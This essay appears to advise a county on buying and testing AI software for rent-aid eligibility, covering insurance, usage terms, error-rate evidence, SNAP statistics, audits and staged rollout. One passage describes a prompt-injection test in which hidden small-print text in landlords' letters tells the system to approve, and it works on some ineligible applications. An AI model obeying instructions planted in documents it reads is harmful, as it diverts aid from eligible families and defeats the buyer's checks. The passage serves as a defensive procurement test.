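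Insurance can make the promise believable, because an insurer with capital stands behind it and has reason to examine the tool before setting a price. Some insurers, however, have moved toward excluding AI from coverage. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies such as professional liability, which is more relevant here because a wrong denial causes financial loss and not usually physical injury.

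Insurers have a particular reason to be wary of shared models. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. The insurer expects to pay an average of $10 million a year, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, it will rarely pay more than about $20 million in a year. If all the customers use one model and fail together, it will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in about one year in 100. An exclusion may therefore reflect fear of simultaneous losses rather than a judgement that a particular tool is poor.

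Specialists still sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from the start-up Armilla in 2025. The county should ask for the policy's exclusions as well as the certificate of insurance, which may list a large professional liability limit without mentioning that AI is excluded. A quote for the exact configuration would be useful even if nobody bought the cover, because an insurer that had seen the test results would have priced the risk.

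### When the terms disclaim the use

The county should also check which uses the model's developer forbids. OpenAI's terms for individual users say that output "may not always be accurate". They also bar using output about a person in ways that could have a "legal or material impact" on that person, such as decisions about housing or credit. A supervisor who used an individual ChatGPT subscription to decide rent-aid cases would break that rule.

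Terms for businesses are less restrictive but still limit delegation. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including housing and essential government services. Google's prohibited-use policy has a similar rule that covers social welfare. Anthropic has required review by a qualified professional for certain high-risk uses in consumer-facing products, including decisions on housing eligibility. Developers revise these terms often, so the county should keep a copy of the version in force when it signs.

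Suppose the vendor's website promises "automated eligibility decisions" but its contract says the output is for information only and the customer is responsible for every decision. The contract will usually also say that it replaces anything a salesperson promised. The county would then be paying to delegate decisions to a vendor that accepts responsibility only for advice.

Such a disclaimer is weak evidence that the tool is bad, because makers of good software disclaim almost everything too. The county can learn more from how the vendor responds to a request to change it. A vendor confident in its tool might accept a short clause that names rent-aid recommendations as an intended use and sets an error limit. If the vendor insists on the disclaimer while its sales staff keep promising automation, it is refusing to take responsibility for the use it is selling. The model's developer may also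 cut off access if it finds a breach of its terms.

### Ranking the offers

The following order, from strongest to weakest, is for a buyer who wants to know whether the tool will decide its cases correctly.

| Offer | What it largely rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the buyer's hidden cases | An error rate well above the limit on similar files | Later changes, rare grave errors, careless users |
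| Audit by someone the buyer assigns, with rechecks | Reports written to please the vendor | Too little access, or the wrong scope |
| Warranty with a high cap and insurance | A vendor that expects many errors and would have to pay for them | Errors nobody counts, losses the policy excludes |
| Safety case with a paid opponent | Obvious gaps in the argument | Dangers neither side imagined |
| Incident and change logs, checked against the buyer's own | A vendor that does not track failures | Selective entries |
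| Audit the vendor arranges, including newer certification schemes | Gross faults within the auditor's scope | Lenient auditors, generic tests |
| Master file | Undisclosed facts about the model, if someone competent reads it | Faults in the vendor's own additions |
| EU self-assessment | A vendor unwilling to sign a declaration | An untested or mistaken declaration |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 | A vendor without basic procedures | Wrong decisions, properly logged |
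| Benchmark scores and system card | A weak underlying model | Poor instructions and document handling |
| Customer references | A vendor with no satisfied customers | Almost anything else |

This ranking would change if the county had a different question. SOC 2 would rank near the top if the county were worried about stolen bank statements, and references would be more useful for learning whether the vendor responds to calls. The offers are also more useful in combination. A warranty needs an honest count of errors, which an assigned auditor can supply, and a test result stays relevant only if a change log shows that the configuration is still the one the county tested.

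### Vendors' replies

Vendors reasonably object that they can't hand over trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from a vendor's instructions or a developer's training methods, and public records laws may require a county to release documents it holds. But a test on hidden cases requires only the tool's outputs, and an auditor that does need secrets can protect them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Trade secrets are therefore a good reason to limit who sees the information, but not to refuse all examination.

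Cost is a stronger objection. If two caseworkers each spend ten minutes on each of 1,700 files, creating the answer key takes about 570 hours and costs roughly $23,000 at $40 an hour, or 15% of a $150,000 annual fee. If fifty counties each demanded a different audit, safety case and warranty, only large vendors could afford to bid, and a small company with a better tool might drop out. Counties can reduce the burden by agreeing on one format and sharing an auditor. They should still test on local files, but they can pay part of the cost themselves, since they keep the answer key and can use it to test the next vendor.

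Developers of general-purpose models also say that they can't foresee every use. This is true of the company that trained the model, but it is a poor excuse for a vendor that advertises a rent-aid product, because the vendor chose the use, wrote the instructions and can list the kinds of file it has tested. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, described a similar division of responsibility for hospitals in MedTech Dive. She said vendors should supply products that keep working, which in her experience doesn't always happen, and hospitals should vet them and use them responsibly.

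A fair contract could divide the work the same way. The developer would disclose changes to the model and its known limits, the vendor would be responsible for how its configuration performs on the kinds of file it lists, and the county would be responsible for how its caseworkers use it. If a caseworker gave the model a file in a language the vendor hadn't listed, the county would be responsible for any resulting error, so the software should send such files to a person before the model recommends anything.

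## How much evidence for which decision

The county still has to decide how much evidence to ask for. A model that sorts the office's post needs less testing than one that refuses families rent aid. The amount needed depends mostly on how harmful a wrong answer would be, whether someone could reverse it in time, how many people the decisions affect, and whether anyone would notice the errors.

### Four features of a decision

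| Feature | What the county asks | What the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | What happens to a household after a wrong answer? | The highest acceptable error rate |
| Reversibility | Can staff correct it before the hearing or the payment? | How much the office can leave to learn in use |
| Number affected | How many such decisions are there in a year? | The size of the test and of the audits |
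| Visibility | Who would notice the error, and would they report it? | Whether complaints are enough or staff must audit at random |

A rough formula combines them. If a tool makes *N* decisions a year with error rate *p*, each error does harm *h*, and staff find and reverse a share *f* of the errors in time, the lasting harm in a year is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *f*) × *h*.

Suppose the software approves 8,000 households a year for $3,000 each, nobody finds the wrong approvals, and the county will tolerate $240,000 a year in misspent aid. The error rate has to be under 1%, and the county needs about 300 clean files to support that. If it tolerates only half as much misspent aid, it needs 600 clean files, but 300 are enough again if checks before payment catch half of the wrong approvals.

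The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire used to set Canada's impact levels, covers severity and reversibility. The Secretariat also suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people. But the tool's list of risk areas does not mention whether errors come to light. The tool also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, which makes a system look safer if the question is about risk. A county would do better to choose the highest-risk answer until it knows the correct one.

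### Two hard pairs

A wrongful denial that a household can quickly appeal may be less worrying than a wrongful approval that nobody notices. Suppose the county puts the harm of a wrongful denial at $15,000, because some of these families will lose their homes, and the harm of a wrongful approval at $3,000, the amount misspent. If 90% of wrongly refused families win an appeal in time, the average lasting harm of a wrongful denial is $1,500, half that of an unnoticed approval. If only 30% win in time, the average rises to $10,500. The two kinds of error do equal harm when timely appeals correct 80% of wrongful denials.

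The county therefore has to measure how many wrongly refused families appeal and win. To appeal, a family also needs a letter it can understand. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports on cases in which US states denied, ended or suspended food aid. In fiscal 2023, 15% of the notices to households were not specific, clear or understandable, and in 7% of cases the state sent no notice. Until the county has its own figures, it should treat wrongful denials as the more dangerous error.

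The second pair exposes a fault in the formula. One model sends 20,000 applicants a list of missing documents, and each mistake wastes about $20 of an applicant's time. Another recommends which of 40 families a year should leave emergency housing, and each mistake does $50,000 of harm. With the same $240,000 limit and no corrections, the formula requires 5 clean files for the first model and 25 for the second. But 25 clean files are consistent with an error rate of about 11%, and no family should face that risk of wrongly losing its shelter just because few other families face it.

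The county therefore also needs a limit on the risk to each person, and it should apply whichever limit is stricter. A large number of applicants can then increase the evidence required, but a small number can't reduce it below what the per-person limit requires. If the county won't accept more than a 1% risk for families in emergency housing, it needs 299 clean cases, which would take more than seven years to collect at 40 a year.

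### Perfection, people or a simpler tool

An error limit also depends on how well the alternatives perform. Buyers can reasonably demand perfect arithmetic, since ordinary software can add up payslips without mistakes. But no tool or caseworker reads whole applications perfectly, so demanding perfection for that task would rule them all out.

The usual alternative is the present human process, but "better than people" can be a low standard if those people are overworked. The county could also spend the vendor's $150,000 annual fee on staff, which would buy 3,750 hours of casework at $40 an hour. A third alternative is simpler, ordinary software that applies the income limit to figures applicants type into a form. Testers could check its rules almost exhaustively. If it did nearly as well as the language model, the county would have little reason to take on the harder job of testing the model.

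### What food-aid error rates measure

Vendors may argue that government caseworkers make so many mistakes that almost any model would be an improvement. The best-known figures on these mistakes come from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income US households buy food. States decide who qualifies, and state and federal reviewers check samples of cases. In June, the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees the programme, put the national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion (USDA (2026)). The previous year's rate was 10.93%, with 9.26% in overpayments and 1.67% in underpayments, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *SNAP*.

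The rate is a share of dollars, not cases, so it does not mean that caseworkers decide one case in ten wrongly. One large mistake can count for more than several small ones. Reviewers add overpayments and underpayments together instead of letting them cancel out. In an example from the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026), a state issues $10 million in benefits, including $200,000 to ineligible households and $300,000 in overpayments to eligible ones. It also underpays other households by $100,000, so its rate is 6%.

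The rate also includes mistakes by households, such as failing to report a rise in income, as APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026) explains. APHSA represents the state agencies, which look bad when the rate is high, but its description of the method matches USDA's. Reviewers ignore monthly differences of up to $58. They may also use information that was not available when the caseworker decided, and can spend far longer on each case.

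The rate's largest omission is wrongful denials. A state that rejected every application would have a payment error rate of zero, as FRAC (2026) pointed out. USDA tracks denials, terminations and suspensions separately in the *case and procedural error rate*, which was 43.81% in fiscal 2024 (USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025)). That figure includes late actions and defective notices as well as wrong decisions, though FRAC treats it as the share of people wrongly refused or cut off. In USDA's breakdown for fiscal 2023, when the total was 44.5%, the decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases. Even that figure is incomplete, because a state may correctly record a denial for a missed interview when the applicant could not get through by phone.

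The two rates can differ widely. Utah's payment error rate was 5.09% in fiscal 2023, less than half the national average, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025). Its case and procedural error rate was 67.15% the following year.

Most states are exploring automation and AI for SNAP eligibility decisions, quality control or case review, according to APHSA's *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy*. From October 2027, many states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay 5% to 15% of SNAP benefit costs. They face no financial penalty for wrongly refusing aid, as Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) notes. A state that chose an AI tool for its effect on the payment error rate could therefore get one that lowers the rate by refusing difficult cases.

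State rates are also imprecise. In *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) calculate that the average standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. A state with a measured rate of 8.5% can't be reliably distinguished from one at 7.1%, but would owe twice the share of benefit costs.

The rent-aid office can't take its human error rate from SNAP, because SNAP has different rules and defines error differently. It has to measure its own caseworkers' error rate on the same files it uses to test the model.

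### The completed rent-aid file

The county begins by writing down the software's intended use. The software may approve a household if its papers meet the income and arrears rules and include a landlord's formal eviction notice. Requiring the notice means the software doesn't have to judge how close the household is to losing its home. About 8,000 of the 20,000 yearly applications should qualify. The software may not refuse anyone. Staff check applicants' names against the court's hearing list, and a caseworker decides every case with a court date. Caseworkers also decide all other applications the software doesn't approve, without seeing a recommendation from it. An approval for the wrong amount counts as an error if it is off by more than $50.

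Next, the office randomly selects 600 past applications that the vendor has not seen. Two caseworkers decide each one again without seeing the original decision, and a supervisor resolves any disagreements. Before the test, the county commits in writing to rejecting the tool if it makes more than eight errors. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5% would almost always pass, while one with a rate of 3% would have less than a 1% chance of passing.

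The model makes 5 errors. The original caseworkers made 12, and ordinary software using the applicants' typed figures makes 21, mostly because people entered weekly wages as monthly ones. The model and the caseworkers were both wrong on three files, so the caseworkers alone were wrong on nine and the model alone on two. If they were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the model would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

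At ten minutes a reading, the answer key costs about $13 a file. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that SNAP reviews cost $100 million a year, or roughly $2,200 for each of the 45,467 cases reviewed in fiscal 2023, partly because reviewers interview households again. The county's caseworkers only read the papers, so they would miss any fact that isn't in them. The office telephones the household and landlord in 60 of the 600 cases to estimate how often that happens.

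The shadow trial then runs for 60 working days while caseworkers decide all 4,800 new applications as usual. A second caseworker independently decides a random sample of 1,700, which become the acceptance test.

| Step | Requirement set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 600 past files | At most 8 errors, and no more than the caseworkers made | 5 errors, against 12 |
| 1,700 files from the shadow trial | At most 10 errors | 8 errors |
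| The 680 of those files that the software would approve alone | Wrong approvals under 1%, with 95% confidence | 2 wrong, so under 0.93% |
| First 20 days of use | At most 8 approvals a day, all checked before payment | 160 approvals, none wrong |
| Next 20 days | About 32 approvals a day, 8 of them audited; halt at 3 wrong | 1 wrong in 160 audited |
| New version | Pass the full retest before the switch | Old version stays until then |

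The office delegates approvals first because a wrongful approval can't leave the applicant homeless and staff can stop it before the money is paid. Nobody reports wrongful approvals, so eight of the office's twelve daily audits cover the software's approvals. The other four cover refusals by caseworkers, so the county can measure wrongful denials, which SNAP's headline error rate does not include.

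The office should mix audit files into the caseworkers' ordinary queue. Otherwise, caseworkers will know that the software did not approve any of the files they see, and they may start reading them with refusal in mind. The audit files only partly hide that signal, so the office should also check whether its refusal rate rises after the launch.

The halt rule trades false alarms against missed faults. If the true rate of wrong approvals stays at 0.3%, a 20-day audit will find three or more only about 1% of the time. If a fault raises the rate to 4%, the audit has a 95% chance of triggering a halt by the end of the period, after about 26 wrong approvals. A rise to 1% would trigger a halt only about one time in five, so the office also needs to review the year's total.

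Pausing an AI system should require less evidence than imposing a financial penalty. SNAP's older penalties, which remain in force, apply only when the low end of the plausible range for a state's error rate exceeds the limit two years in a row. The county could use a similar test before demanding a refund from the vendor. But it should pause the software on much weaker evidence to protect applicants, since caseworkers can take over the next morning.

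The purchase is less attractive financially than the error counts suggest. If each straightforward approval takes a caseworker half an hour, including letters and payment forms, the software saves 4,000 hours a year. The audits use 500 of those hours, and the vendor's fee would pay for slightly more caseworker time than the remaining 3,500. The county would mainly be paying for faster decisions and perhaps fewer mistakes, so it should ask for a lower fee while the software's role is this limited.

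### A result that should stop the purchase

Suppose the software achieves all the results in the table, but a supervisor also tests it on 20 ineligible applications. The supervisor adds a sentence in small print at the bottom of each landlord's letter, saying that the household meets every rule and the system should approve the application. The software approves three of the 20.

The county should stop the purchase. The test on 1,700 random files measured how often the software errs when applicants aren't trying to fool it. Once one person discovers the trick, others can copy it, and the measured error rate no longer applies. A hundred such applications at $3,000 each could take $300,000 from the fund, and if only a quarter of approvals are audited, many would go unnoticed.

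The vendor will probably offer to block that sentence. Someone trying hard to defeat the fix would then need to run a new test, because an applicant has to find only one wording that works. It would be safer to confirm the landlord's details and the arrears through a separate channel before payment, but that is a different configuration and needs its own evidence.

### The cost of waiting

Delay also harms people if the model makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, because every month of testing leaves some families with wrong decisions that using the model would have prevented.

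Suppose the software would decide all 20,000 applications. Caseworkers make 400 wrong decisions a year. The county thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is good and would make 100 wrong decisions a year, and a 20% chance that it is poor and would make 1,000.

| Plan | Wrong decisions in the first year if the model is good | If it is poor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the caseworkers | 400 | 400 | 400 |
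| Launch without testing or audits | 100 | 1,000 | 280 |
| Test for three months, then decide | 175 | 400 | 220 |
| Launch at once and stop a poor model after ten working days | 100 | 424 | 165 |

On these figures, the objection is largely right. Even an untested launch is better on average than never using the model, and an immediate launch with good audits is better than a three-month test. It isn't cautious for a buyer to keep asking for more evidence while an error-prone process continues.

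But the table counts every error as equally bad and assumes that the audits work. In ten days, a poor model would decide 800 applications and get about 40 wrong. The audit would find about six of them. To find the rest, ten caseworkers would have to spend about two days deciding all 800 again, on top of their normal work, and some eviction dates might already have passed. The case for launching early is therefore good for approvals that staff can check before payment, but poor for denials. The county could move the first 20 days of checked approvals into the shadow trial, which would save a month without exposing applicants to unchecked decisions.

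The county can also shorten the wait by preparing before a vendor arrives. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. They accept that slowing down can give people more time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. In medicine, for example, they argue that the years clinical trials take should lead people to ask how testing could be faster.

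This is a thesis about society as a whole, offered as a research agenda more than a proven result, but it fits the county well. A better model would not give the office an answer key, a trained auditor or a working appeals process. If caseworkers routinely decided 50 random files a month twice, the office would always have 600 recent test cases, and would learn about its own mistakes even if it never bought any AI. These checks would still be necessary even if AI progress were very rapid. The next model may well need fewer corrections, but the county would need the test files to find that out.

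### Small vendors and early users

Heavy demands for evidence can favour large vendors, which have lawyers, certificates and enough money to wait for a contract. The plan above puts most of the work on the county. Creating the first answer key costs about $8,000 in staff time, and the extra readings in the shadow trial cost about $11,000. A vendor that pays 50 cents a file for its underlying model can run the first 600 files for $300. A small company with a good tool should prefer this plan to being judged on its brochures.

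The vendor would still have to support a three-month shadow trial. The county could pay $37,500 for the trial, a quarter of the annual fee, whether or not the tool passes. This makes a failed purchase more expensive for the county. It also doesn't help a small vendor that can't back a large warranty, so large vendors will keep some advantage.

The third objection is that staged use exposes people to the software's errors before the county has proof that it is reliable. This is true, and no test before launch can remove the problem entirely. The evidence for the rent-aid software is consistent with up to 0.93% of its approvals being wrong, or about 74 a year. If the fund runs out in November, some families will go without help because money went to the wrong households, and nobody will be able to identify or compensate those families. The present process has the same defect, but that justifies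 a carefully limited trial only if the software seems likely to do better than the caseworkers. The county should also say publicly that it is running a trial.

### When the county should not delegate

For some decisions, even a good tool can't meet these requirements. The 40 emergency-housing cases a year are too few to test the tool on, and mistakes are too serious to discover by putting it into use. Cases from other counties would help only if their rules and families were similar. A safety case could describe the tool's design in detail, but it couldn't replace the missing test results.

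A second kind of decision has no agreed right answer. If two caseworkers and a supervisor can't say which of two families is closer to losing its home, and later evictions don't settle the question, a high agreement score shows only that the model reproduces someone's judgement. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Their evidence comes from AI research rather than benefits, but the distinction supports leaving this judgement to staff and the arithmetic to software.

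The county should also refuse to delegate if it can't keep its evidence current or act on it. If the vendor changes the model every two weeks and a retest takes three weeks, the office will always be using an untested version. A rule for halting the software is useless if the office has cut so many staff that nobody can take over. If applicants rarely appeal and the office can't afford random audits, wrong denials would stay hidden, and no result from before the launch would justify letting the software refuse people for years.

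Sometimes the obstacle to delegating a decision is legal, and greater accuracy would not remove it. PANELFIT, a set of European guidelines on data protection, quotes advice from EU regulators that an organisation should not make a fully automated, high-impact decision based on a profile of someone unless it has that person's consent, a contract or a law that permits such decisions. Otherwise, a human must be involved substantially enough that the decision is no longer fully automated.

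Keeping a person in charge doesn't prove that the decision is sound. Nobody has validated the caseworkers' judgement of hardship either, and 40 emergency-housing cases are too few to measure their accuracy or the software's. But a caseworker can ask the family a question, explain the decision at an appeal and answer for it, and one caseworker's blind spot won't affect families in every county that bought the software. These are reasons to prefer a person when the evidence can't settle which is more accurate. They would be weaker if the office's own audits showed that its caseworkers often got these cases wrong. The county should then first try adding a second reader or holding a hearing before the family has to leave.
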